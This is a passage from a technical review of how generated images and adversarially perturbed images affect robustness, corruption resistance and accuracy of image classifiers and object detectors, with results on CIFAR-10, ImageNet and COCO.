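On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes, robust accuracy depended heavily on how much real data the generator was trained on. It was 21.6% without generated images, 23.4% with a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.3% with a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the gain to 31.3% depends on extra real photographs that had to be collected, many of them in the same 200 classes. The CIFAR-10 results are much better evidence that generated images can reduce the need for real ones.

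### Scaling up, and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from three generators and had seven levels of quality, and the networks saw nearly every image just once. To these runs they fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With their fitted constants, it simplifies to

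$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise the floor and also leave less to gain from adding more of them. The formula predicted the loss well for two quality levels that played no part in the fit.

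They then used the formula to plan larger runs. It implied that Wang and colleagues' network was too big for the number of images it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the original network, which had 267 million. Their best network had 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Its robust accuracy was 73.7% and its clean accuracy was 93.7%. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, still reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

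The paper doesn't state what data its generators were trained on. The quality scores of one generator, EDM, match those of the version trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

For the best network, the three terms of the formula are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, so the floor accounts for four-fifths of the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line, roughly $1.26-0.75L$. By this conversion, doubling both the network and the dataset, which requires four times as much computation, would add only about 1.5 points. An infinitely large network would reach about 84% with unlimited images of the present quality and about 90% with perfect images. Approaching 90% would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

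The 90% ceiling is a long extrapolation. A second fitted formula has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which converts to about 87%. Both formulas describe WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and a different architecture or training method could have a different ceiling.

### Attacks that change what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling is below 100% because some attacked images no longer match their labels. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three team members also classified the unaltered versions.

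If people got all of the other 7,371 attacked images right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, which is very close to the predicted ceiling, though the match could be a coincidence. The attack doesn't account for all of the remaining 9.5%, because going by the reported averages, people also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images wrong. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that some are hard to make out.

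The team classed 727 images, or 7% of the test set, as invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the attack had added recognisable parts of another animal. Leaving out all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimated human average to 96.5%.

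The assumption that a perturbed example keeps its label holds well for ordinary networks but less well for robust ones. Attacks on ordinary networks succeed with changes that people barely notice. A robust network resists those changes, so an attack has to alter features that people also rely on. This can happen even with the weaker attacks used during training. In one example, ten steps of PGD turned a horse into something that could pass for a dog. Training on such an image with the label "horse" teaches the network something false.

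### Using what the generator has learned

A diffusion model has to recognise what is in a noisy picture before it can clean it up. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) use this knowledge directly. They feed the unaltered training image, with a little noise added, into a frozen diffusion model and read out its internal representation, a long list of numbers from the middle of the network. The classifier gets the perturbed version of the same image. The training loss becomes

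$$L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\cos\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}\big),$$

where $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the adversarial training loss, the two $h$ are the internal representations, and $g$ is a small trainable network that translates between them. The extra term rewards the classifier for representing the perturbed image much as the diffusion model represents the clean one. It adds nothing to the cost of running the finished classifier.

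On CIFAR-10, the improvement was small but consistent for both robust and clean accuracy. With 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, robust accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.0% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%. The gains were larger without generated images, at 2.4 points of robust accuracy and 4.6 points of clean accuracy for a WideResNet. The diffusion model was the same EDM that had generated the images, so all of these results came from 50,000 real images.

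The generative training seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues instead took the representations from a network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy was 62.6%, lower than the 63.4% they got with no representations.

Diffusion representations and generated images also improved robustness on full-size ImageNet photographs with a limit of 4/255. Gowal and colleagues had earlier gained less than one point there from 5 million generated images. In the newer experiment, a ConvNeXt network had a robust accuracy of 49.4% with neither addition, 51.8% with the diffusion representations, 54.3% with 4 million generated images and 56.4% with both. Clean accuracy rose from 71.9% to 76.3%. These networks started from DINOv3, a vision model pre-trained on a very large outside collection, so the results show that generated images still help when real data is plentiful, but not how much real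 data the images replace.

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has moved little since 2024. The most robust network listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.3%. It applies MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training, to the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually compare their networks with other robust ones, which hides how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of ordinary models. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

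| Benchmark and attack limit | Models | Loss against the same or a similar architecture | Loss against exactly the same architecture | Loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ up to 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ up to 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ up to 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ up to 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

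The last column overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best ordinary models also have different architectures. Matching the architectures is fairer but imprecise. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact architecture, so he used a similar architecture. For example, he matched the large WideResNet with a much smaller related model. Only ten of the CIFAR-100 matches are exact. The ordinary results also come from different papers with different training methods.

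These averages mix old and new models, trained with and without generated images. The medium WideResNet shows the images' contribution more clearly, because an exactly matching model trained normally has a clean accuracy of 96.0%. Wang and colleagues got 84.6% from adversarial training without generated images, and 92.4% with 20 million generated images and longer training. The extra images therefore cut the loss of clean accuracy by around two-thirds, from over 11 points to 3.6, while raising robust accuracy by 13 points. This agrees with the theory that a shortage of data causes at least part of the loss.

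The loss of accuracy remains larger on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images of each. The same network reached 72.6% accuracy after adversarial training with 50 million generated images, compared with 80.8% after ordinary training.

### Real images saved, computing spent

For CIFAR-10, developers can now get more robustness from 50,000 real images and a generator than they could in 2020 from those images plus 500,000 others. The trade-off is mostly more computation. Each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and there are many more updates. Without generated images, training beyond about 90 epochs doesn't help, whereas with 20 million it was still bringing slight improvements at 2,400. Generating the images also takes computation, and 50 million of them at 20 denoising steps each require a billion steps.

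Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took over $10^{21}$ operations to train, by their estimates about a thirtieth of what a 7-billion-parameter Llama language model took. That is a lot of compute for sorting tiny images into ten classes, and the network still misclassifies a quarter of them under attack. For a developer who expects no attacks and only needs high accuracy on unaltered photographs, ordinary training on the original 50,000 images takes less compute and is more accurate.

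## Experiments: perturbed images used to improve accuracy in new conditions

Most developers of perception models worry more about fog, darkness and unfamiliar cities than about attackers. Standard adversarial training is a poor fit for them because it lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. But some researchers have used perturbed images to raise accuracy, either by measuring the size of a perturbation differently or by having the network process clean and perturbed images differently.

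### Worst cases in the network's own features

A pixel limit such as 8/255 rules out large changes such as nightfall. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, therefore measured distance in features, the list of numbers $h_\theta(x)$ that the network computes just before its final layer. They had training data from a single source and no images from the conditions in which they would test. Their aim was to minimise the worst average loss over all distributions near the training distribution $P_0$:

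$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,D_\theta(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $D_\theta$ is a Wasserstein distance based on squared distances between features, and images may not change their label as they move. Nobody can search through all such distributions, so Volpi and colleagues replaced the limit $\rho$ with a price $\gamma$ on distance. The inner problem then becomes a separate search for each image $x_0$:

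$$\max_x\;\Big\{L(f_\theta(x),y)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_\theta(x_0)\|^2\Big\}.$$

A large penalty weight $\gamma$ keeps the new image close to the original. For small changes, the search raises the loss by about $\|\nabla_h L\|^2/(2\gamma)$. This increase is almost zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near 1, so the training signal comes mostly from images where that probability is lower.

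Training alternates between fitting the network and making new images. On handwritten digits, starting from 10,000 images, each round went like this:

1. Update the network 100 times on the current dataset.
2. Draw 10,000 images from the dataset and change each one in 15 small steps that raise the loss minus the price of distance.
3. Add the changed images to the dataset with their original labels.

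After up to four rounds, the network trains on the whole collection, which by then holds up to 50,000 images. Standard adversarial training instead uses each perturbed image for one update and then discards it.

### Results on digits and street scenes

The table shows accuracy after training on MNIST with $\gamma = 1$. MNIST-M places MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, SYN contains computer-drawn digits, and USPS is another set of handwritten digits.

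| Test set | Ordinary training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

More rounds helped on the three sets that look least like MNIST. On USPS, which looks much like MNIST, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training at all 44 combinations of distance penalty and number of rounds. The gains are also small compared with the remaining error, since a classifier that reads only a third of house numbers correctly is not accurate enough to be useful. Volpi and colleagues also compared their method with ADDA, which adapts a network using unlabelled images from the target. ADDA did clearly better on USPS, slightly better on MNIST-M and worse on SYN.

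The penalty $\gamma$ is hard to set because a developer who doesn't know the target conditions has nothing to tune it on. The team therefore trained several digit classifiers with different values of $\gamma$ and used whichever was most confident about each test image. This further improved accuracy on the unfamiliar sets.

They also tested the method on SYNTHIA, a collection of rendered street scenes. The network had to label every pixel, and its score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Each training set held 900 images from one place in one condition, such as a highway at night. For the highway-at-night set, one round of worst-case images raised the average score from 13.1 to 21.8 across two other places in five conditions each. All 50 scores improved for the networks trained on highway scenes.

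By contrast, training with perturbed images lowered nine of ten scores when the training scenes showed spring in a New York-like city, and the average dropped from 20.2 to 17.9. Ordinary training transferred better from this set than from any other, so there may have been less to gain. All the scenes came from one simulator, so the experiment didn't directly test performance on real roads.

### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed images

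In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) aimed to raise accuracy on ImageNet itself. Earlier attempts to train on a mixture of clean and perturbed ImageNet photographs had lowered accuracy, and the team suspected that batch normalisation was the cause. A batch normalisation layer rescales each feature using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and keeps running averages of both for use on test images.

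Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Normalisation then gives the clean images a mean of about −0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.7, instead of the 0 and 1 they would have in a batch of their own. The later layers have to handle two groups that are off-centre in opposite directions.

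The team's method, AdvProp, gives perturbed images their own batch normalisation layers, which the attack uses too. Clean and perturbed images share all the other layers, and the training loss is the sum of their losses. Developers delete the extra layers after training, so the finished network is no bigger or slower.

The table compares ordinary training with AdvProp for the smallest and largest of eight EfficientNets, a family of image networks. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs, and Stylized-ImageNet contains photographs whose textures have been replaced with those of paintings.

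| Test set | B0, ordinary | B0, AdvProp | B7, ordinary | B7, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 77.3% | 77.6% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 70.7 | 66.2 | 59.4 | 52.9 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 6.7% | 7.1% | 37.7% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 13.1% | 14.6% | 21.8% | 26.6% |

For the large network, the gains on shifted test sets were many times the gain on ordinary photographs. AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of a still larger network, B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%, beating a model pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. Because B8 was already at 84.8% without the perturbed images and the two models have different architectures, this result doesn't show that perturbed images can replace billions of real ones.

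The separate layers matter for some networks. On ResNet-50, mixing clean and perturbed images in shared layers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. For B7, shared layers were only 0.1 points worse than separate ones on ImageNet, but 4.3 points worse on ImageNet-A. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at representing both kinds of image in the same way. As evidence, they tested clean images with the layers meant for perturbed ones, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points for B0 and only 1.9 for B7.

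### Stronger perturbations need larger networks

B0 did best with the weakest perturbations, at most 1/255 per pixel. At 4/255 its accuracy was 77.1%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. B7's accuracy rose from 85.0% at 1/255 to 85.2% at 4/255 and 85.3% at 6/255. The earlier studies that found only harm used 16/255 on weaker networks, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

AdvProp with five attack steps per image takes seven times as much compute as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that limiting AdvProp to the compute of ordinary training reduced its accuracy from 77.0% to 66.8%. A redesigned version reached 76.5% with the same compute.

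Stronger perturbations produce more images that the network still gets wrong after training. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue that the network has learned these images better than the ones it gets right, whereas the usual view is that it has not learned them well enough and should concentrate on them. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks changed its raw output scores less when they succeeded than when they failed. Their explanation is that the network has learned to ignore the perturbations on these hard images, which leaves the decision boundary too close to the images.

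The measurement is less conclusive than it looks because the successful attacks include images that the network got wrong before the attack. Going by the paper's accuracy figures, these make up about a third of the group, and their scores did not need to change for the attack to count as successful.

Wang and Liu's proposed remedy helps somewhat. It adds a term to the loss so that half a perturbation changes the output half as much as the full one. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.2% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 48.0%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy barely changed.

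### Object detectors, and the amount of real data

Developers usually build a detector by fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier on images with labelled boxes. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy and robustness advantages of an AdvProp classifier did not last through fine-tuning, so they moved the perturbed images into that stage.

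A detector has one loss for labels and another for box positions, and attacking their sum works poorly because the pixel changes that increase one loss often conflict with those that increase the other. The team's method, Det-AdvProp, attacks each loss separately and keeps whichever perturbed image has the higher total loss. As in AdvProp, perturbed images have their own normalisation layers.

Det-AdvProp raised mean average precision on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, by 0.3 to 0.8 points for six sizes of detector. Some of this may be luck, since the type of attack for each detector was chosen by the detector's score on the same images. The gains were larger under artificial corruption, from 0.8 points for the smallest detector to 2.7 for the second largest. Without Det-AdvProp, the largest detector scored 51.3 on clean images and 31.4 on corrupted ones. Det-AdvProp raised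 the score on corrupted images to 33.7, recovering about 12% of the loss. On PASCAL VOC, another photograph collection, the gains were 0.2 to 0.8 points.

Perturbed images seem to help more when real data is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained detectors for a single kind of object and got these results:

| Object | Training images | Ordinary training | Det-AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1,585 | 25.4 | 28.7 |
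| Truck | 6,377 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| Person | 66,808 | 58.2 | 58.5 |

Three classes are a small sample, and donuts are also smaller than people. But detectors trained without ImageNet pre-training, and therefore on much less real data, also gained more, by up to 2.1 points. Neither experiment varied only the number of real images, so we can't tell from them how many real images the perturbed ones could replace.

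### Resistance to one attack may not cover another

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, aimed to make detectors resistant to attack and used much stronger perturbations than Chen and colleagues. They fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 detector on PASCAL VOC photographs altered by existing attacks. EBAD makes a detector mislabel objects, and OSFD disrupts its internal features so that both labels and boxes are wrong. The table gives mean average precision in percent, with EBAD at a strength of 50/255.

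| Fine-tuned on | Unaltered photographs | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on one attack only partially protected against the other, whereas training on a mixture of the two protected against each nearly as well as training on that attack alone. Winter and colleagues seem to have computed the attacks against the original detector, so an attacker who targets the retrained detector might do more damage.

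None of these detectors beat ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered photographs. The one trained on EBAD even scored higher on photographs with a weak version of the attack (70.0) than on unaltered ones (68.7). It had trained only on perturbed images, so this result fits Xie and colleagues' view that clean and perturbed images come from different distributions. Mixing clean photographs into the training set reduced robustness much more than it improved accuracy on unaltered photographs. When the share of images altered by a third attack, CAA, fell from 100% to 25%, the score on unaltered photographs rose by about 2 points, but the score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

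Fine-tuning only on real, unaltered images from VOC, the target collection, raised the score against a weak version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7. The paper notes that it is an open question whether resistance to attacks also helps in different weather or light, or with another sensor.

### Why fog is different from noise

For classifiers, there is some evidence that whether training on perturbed images helps in new conditions depends on how those conditions change the image. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (2020) cites a finding that adversarial training and training on random noise both improve performance on all kinds of noise and many kinds of blur, but worsen it in fog and at low contrast. Noise alters an image from one pixel to the next (a high-frequency change), while fog and low contrast alter large areas gradually (a low-frequency change).

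Training on low-frequency perturbations does not solve this. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) added random noise with the same mix of frequencies as artificial fog to the training images. The classifier became more resistant to low-frequency perturbations but less accurate on the fog images. The paper suggests that natural images carry most of their information in low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not gradual changes. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that ignoring fine detail considerably reduces accuracy on clean images.

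Det-AdvProp, however, improved detection under all 15 corruptions, including fog and low contrast. Its perturbations were much weaker than usual, and the detector also trained on clean images with separate normalisation layers, which may have prevented the harm. Even so, the largest gains came with random noise, the corruption most similar to a perturbation.

### Generated images with borrowed textures

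The best recent results on corrupted images come from a method that uses no attack. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) started from a million images that Wang and colleagues had generated with the diffusion model EDM. They repainted some of the real and generated images, each in the style of one of 1,000 paintings. A network extracts features from the image, replaces their mean and standard deviation with those of the painting's features, and turns the result back into a picture. This changes the textures but mostly preserves the shapes, so a classifier has to rely more on shape. They also applied a simple random distortion, such as a rotation or a colour change, to many of the images.

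Generated images made up about half of each training batch. The table shows accuracy on clean and corrupted versions of two test sets, from the best of three runs.

| Added to the real images | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| Generated images | 80.3% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 33.7% |
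| Distortions | 81.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| Distortions and styles | 82.1% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 44.4% |
| Distortions, styles and generated images | 82.4% | 71.6% | 73.1% | 48.0% |

On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement comes from simple distortions, and adding generated images to distortions and styles gains only 1.5 points. Generated images add more on TinyImageNet, partly because the generator had again been trained on all of ImageNet.

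Repainting made the generated images much worse as measured by FID, the usual quality score. On CIFAR-100, FID rose from 3.3 without repainting to between 10 and 13 at the settings that gave the best classifiers. Siedel and colleagues think that repainting removes the unrealistic textures of generated images and keeps their shapes, which are better. These FID results limit the earlier finding that a lower FID goes with more useful images. That finding came from varying the quality of one generator's unrepainted output.

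With 600 epochs of training and some further distortions, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 reached 74.9%, compared with 72.8% for NoisyMix, the previous best method, which uses no generated images. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, 93.5% against 92.8%. Repainting makes each epoch take about 2.7 times as long. Adding mixup and CutMix to the method lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 by 2.5 points.

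Siedel and colleagues also tested on corruptions that other researchers had chosen to be unlike the standard 15. On CIFAR-100, the combination in the last row of the table improved accuracy by 23 points on the standard corruptions but by 15 on the unfamiliar ones. A rival method uses no generated images and instead blends images and adds noise to their features. It was 3 points less accurate than the combination on the standard corruptions and nearly 1 point more accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

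## Experiments: new images generated to be hard for the learner

Perturbing or repainting a photograph leaves its scene the same, but a text-to-image generator can produce scenes that nobody has photographed, in any quantity. The class name in the prompt serves as the label. In practice, though, generating more images stops improving the classifier well before it is good.

### Why more generated images stop helping

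Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, trained vision transformers only on generated images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested them on real photographs. The loss followed a power law up to about 4 million images, with a flatter slope than for real images, and then levelled off. This levelling off was partly due to the classifier's size, since a larger transformer kept improving up to about 8 million images.

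The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's test images. The prompts were either class names alone or class names with a caption, such as "Tench, a man holding a fish".

| Images from Stable Diffusion | Class names | Class names and captions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| 4 million | 44.3% | 52.7% |
| 16 million | 45.6% | 54.8% |
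| 64 million | 46.0% | 55.0% |

The same kind of classifier scored 45.1% when it trained on 250,000 real photographs, 55.7% with 500,000 and 68.8% with all 1.3 million. With class names, 64 million generated images were therefore equivalent to a little over 250,000 real photographs, and with captions they were equivalent to a little under 500,000. The captions also bring in some real data, because another model generated them from ImageNet's training photographs.

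Accuracy also depends on guidance strength, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. With class names as prompts and 1.3 million generated images, accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs was 48.1% at a strength of 1.5 and 31.2% at the default of 7.5. Stronger guidance made the images easier to recognise but more alike.

Fan and colleagues mainly blame concepts that the generators can't draw. Classes with recognisable pictures improved steadily as the dataset grew, some faster than with real photographs, while other classes hardly improved. The variety of pictures within a class was almost unrelated to how fast the class improved, although they suspect their measure of variety was noisy.

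Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, found that variety matters. They called a real image typical if it was the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in its class. Generated images resembled typical images more than atypical ones, but classifiers did worse on the atypical ones. They then selected generated images that were close to real ones but in a direction away from the typical ones. Training on this selection matched the accuracy of training on real data with up to 40% fewer generated images.

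Generated images can help much more when added to a small real dataset than to a large one. Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and measured its average accuracy on 15 other datasets. With a million captions and their real images, it scored 9.9%. Adding a generated image for each caption raised this to 16.5%, close to the 17.6% it scored with 2 million real pairs. With 371 million captions, the same addition raised the score only from 65.7% to 66.1%.

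### Steering the generator by the classifier's uncertainty

If most new images resemble old ones, a natural remedy is to ask the generator for images that the classifier can't yet handle. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues call their method for this Deliberate Practice. It works as follows:

1. Generate a starting set from plain class names and begin training the classifier on it.
2. At regular intervals, measure accuracy on a fixed set of real validation images.
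3. When accuracy has not improved for a certain number of checks, generate a new batch and steer the generator towards images on which the current classifier is uncertain.
4. Add the new images to the old ones and resume training, drawing at random from the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Near the end of the training budget, stop adding images and gradually lower the learning rate.

The steering happens inside the diffusion model. At each denoising step the model estimates how to change the noisy image $x_t$ so that it becomes more probable as a picture of class $y$. Deliberate Practice adds a second direction of change, in which the classifier's uncertainty rises:

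$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)\;+\;\omega\,\nabla_{x_t}H\big(f(\hat x_0)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\hat x_0$ is the generator's current guess at the finished picture, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the steering. $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities $p_k$:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy is 0 when the classifier gives all the probability to one class, 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two classes, and 6.9 when it does so among 1,000 classes.

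Because the classifier uses the guess $\hat x_0$, it can evaluate a picture before the generator finishes it. The early guesses are blurry, but they already show the main colours and shapes. A steered image took 1.82 times as long to make as an ordinary one, but generating a large pool and throwing most of it away took about five times as much compute as steering for similar accuracy.

The first direction in the formula keeps the picture true to its label, but too large an $\omega$ overpowers it. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 61.6% without steering to 66.7% at $\omega = 0.03$ and 68.0% at 0.05, then fell to 66.9% at 0.07. Adding unsteered images during training worked no better than generating them all in advance, so the gain comes from the steering. None of these tests used one fixed classifier for all the steering, so they leave open how much the repeated updates contribute.

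### Fewer images and a higher plateau

The next table compares Deliberate Practice with unsteered images on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Every classifier trained for the same number of updates and was tested on real validation photographs.

| Generated images | Unsteered | Deliberate Practice |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 39.3% | 42.6% |
| About 650,000 | 42.5% | 47.9% |
| 1.3 million | 44.1% | 50.2% |
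| 13 million | 45.6% | 51.2% |

With 640,000 images, Deliberate Practice beat 13 million unsteered ones. Half of the 640,000 were ordinary starting images, so making the set cost about as much as making 900,000 ordinary images, or a fourteenth of the cost of 13 million. On ImageNet-100 the saving looks even larger, with 62.7% from 128,000 images against 62.3% from 4 million unsteered ones. (The paper's text claims a more modest saving of 7.5 times, which doesn't match its own detailed results.)

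Steered images also reach a plateau, but a higher one. Increasing their number tenfold, from 1.3 to 13 million, added just one percentage point.

In a longer run with 9.1 million images, Deliberate Practice reached 55.1% on the validation photographs and 49.3% on ImageNet-V2. Based on Fan and colleagues' results, training on about 330,000 real photographs would give the same ImageNet-V2 score, though this estimate is rough because the two teams trained their classifiers differently. Fan and colleagues also reached 55.0% on the validation photographs with only 1.3 million unsteered images, using prompts that included captions of real photographs. More varied prompts can therefore improve accuracy about as much as steering, at least when real photographs are available to caption.

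Deliberate Practice also relies on the 50,000 labelled validation photographs it uses to decide when to generate new images. Training on those photographs directly would probably have worked much worse, since Fan and colleagues got only 36.3% on ImageNet-V2 from 125,000 real photographs. Reusing the validation set doesn't seem to have inflated the results, because the classifier scored 55.7% on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, which it had never seen. The method relies much more on the web images used to train its generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

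Askari-Hemmat and colleagues chose this 2022 generator because the newer ones they tried were worse for training. With 130,000 unsteered images of the ImageNet-100 classes, accuracy was 59.2% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 55.9% with version 2.1 and 52.8% with the XL version. They suspect that the newer versions produce less varied pictures. But Fan and colleagues, using caption prompts and 1.3 million images, got higher accuracy with Google's Imagen (61.5%) than with Stable Diffusion (55.0%). Neither comparison involved steering, so neither shows whether a newer generator would gain more or less from it.

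### Better on drawings, worse on photographs

The table compares training on real images with training on generated images, using scores on several test sets. The first two columns of scores come from Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, and the last two come from Fan and colleagues' unsteered images. The prompts for the last column came from 80 sentence templates that OpenAI wrote for CLIP.

| Test images | 1.3 million real photographs | 9.1 million images, Deliberate Practice | 64 million images, class names | 64 million images, templates |
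|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photographs | 82.6% | 55.1% | 54% | – |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9% | 49.3% | 46.0% | 49.6% |
| Artistic renditions | 44.6% | 57.2% | 52.5% | 69.3% |
| Sketches | 32.5% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 44.7% |
| Naturally hard photographs | 29.4% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 11.5% |

Hardness can't be the main reason for the high scores on renditions, because unsteered images beat real photographs there too. A more likely reason is that ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, while the generator was trained on many drawings and paintings from the web. An earlier paper, *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2023), noted that a generator prompted for a toucan mostly produced drawings of one. The templates include phrases such as "a drawing of" and "a sculpture of", and a learner trained on 2 million unsteered images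 made with them scored 61.9% on renditions. A developer who expects drawings in the target environment can therefore just prompt the generator for drawings.

The low scores on ordinary photographs have a similar cause, since a classifier trained mostly on drawings of toucans is poorly prepared for photographs of them. Some labels are also wrong. In ImageNet, "sorrel" means a reddish-brown horse, but the generator drew the plant called sorrel. For "carpenter's plane" it drew wooden aircraft. Steering can't correct such mistakes, because it only pushes the generator toward pictures of the plant that are harder to classify. In the linear theory, too, hard examples are the best choice only when their labels are reliable.

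On the naturally hard photographs, Deliberate Practice scored higher than Fan and colleagues' unsteered images from class names but remained far behind real photographs, even though hard training images seem like they should help most there. The generated images may lack everyday settings rather than difficulty. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, 64 million images made from captions scored 16.0%, not far below the 18.7% from 1.3 million real photographs. The captions describe what surrounds the object, whereas a steered image can confuse the classifier with an odd colour without looking anything like a cluttered snapshot.

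### Rare classes and rare conditions

The 2023 paper used steering for a different purpose, to fill gaps in a real dataset. Its main test used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 115,800 photographs, between 5 and 1,280 per class. The team trained a classifier on these photographs, then used it to steer the generator. Unlike Deliberate Practice, this method takes feedback from the classifier only once.

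To avoid mistakes like the sorrel plant, the team gave the generator a random real photograph of the class along with the class name. They also blanked out random parts of the photograph's numerical description, because otherwise the new images were too similar to the photograph. They generated enough images to bring every class up to 1,300 and trained a new classifier on batches that were half real and half generated.

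The experiments compared three signals for steering image generation: the classifier's loss, its entropy, and a "hardness score" that measures how far an image lies from the average of its class in the classifier's features.

| Generated images added | All classes | Classes with fewer than 20 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| From class names | 57.9% | 50.3% |
| From class names and photographs | 58.9% | 51.1% |
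| The same, steered by loss | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| The same, steered by hardness score | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| The same, steered by entropy | 64.7% | 59.1% |

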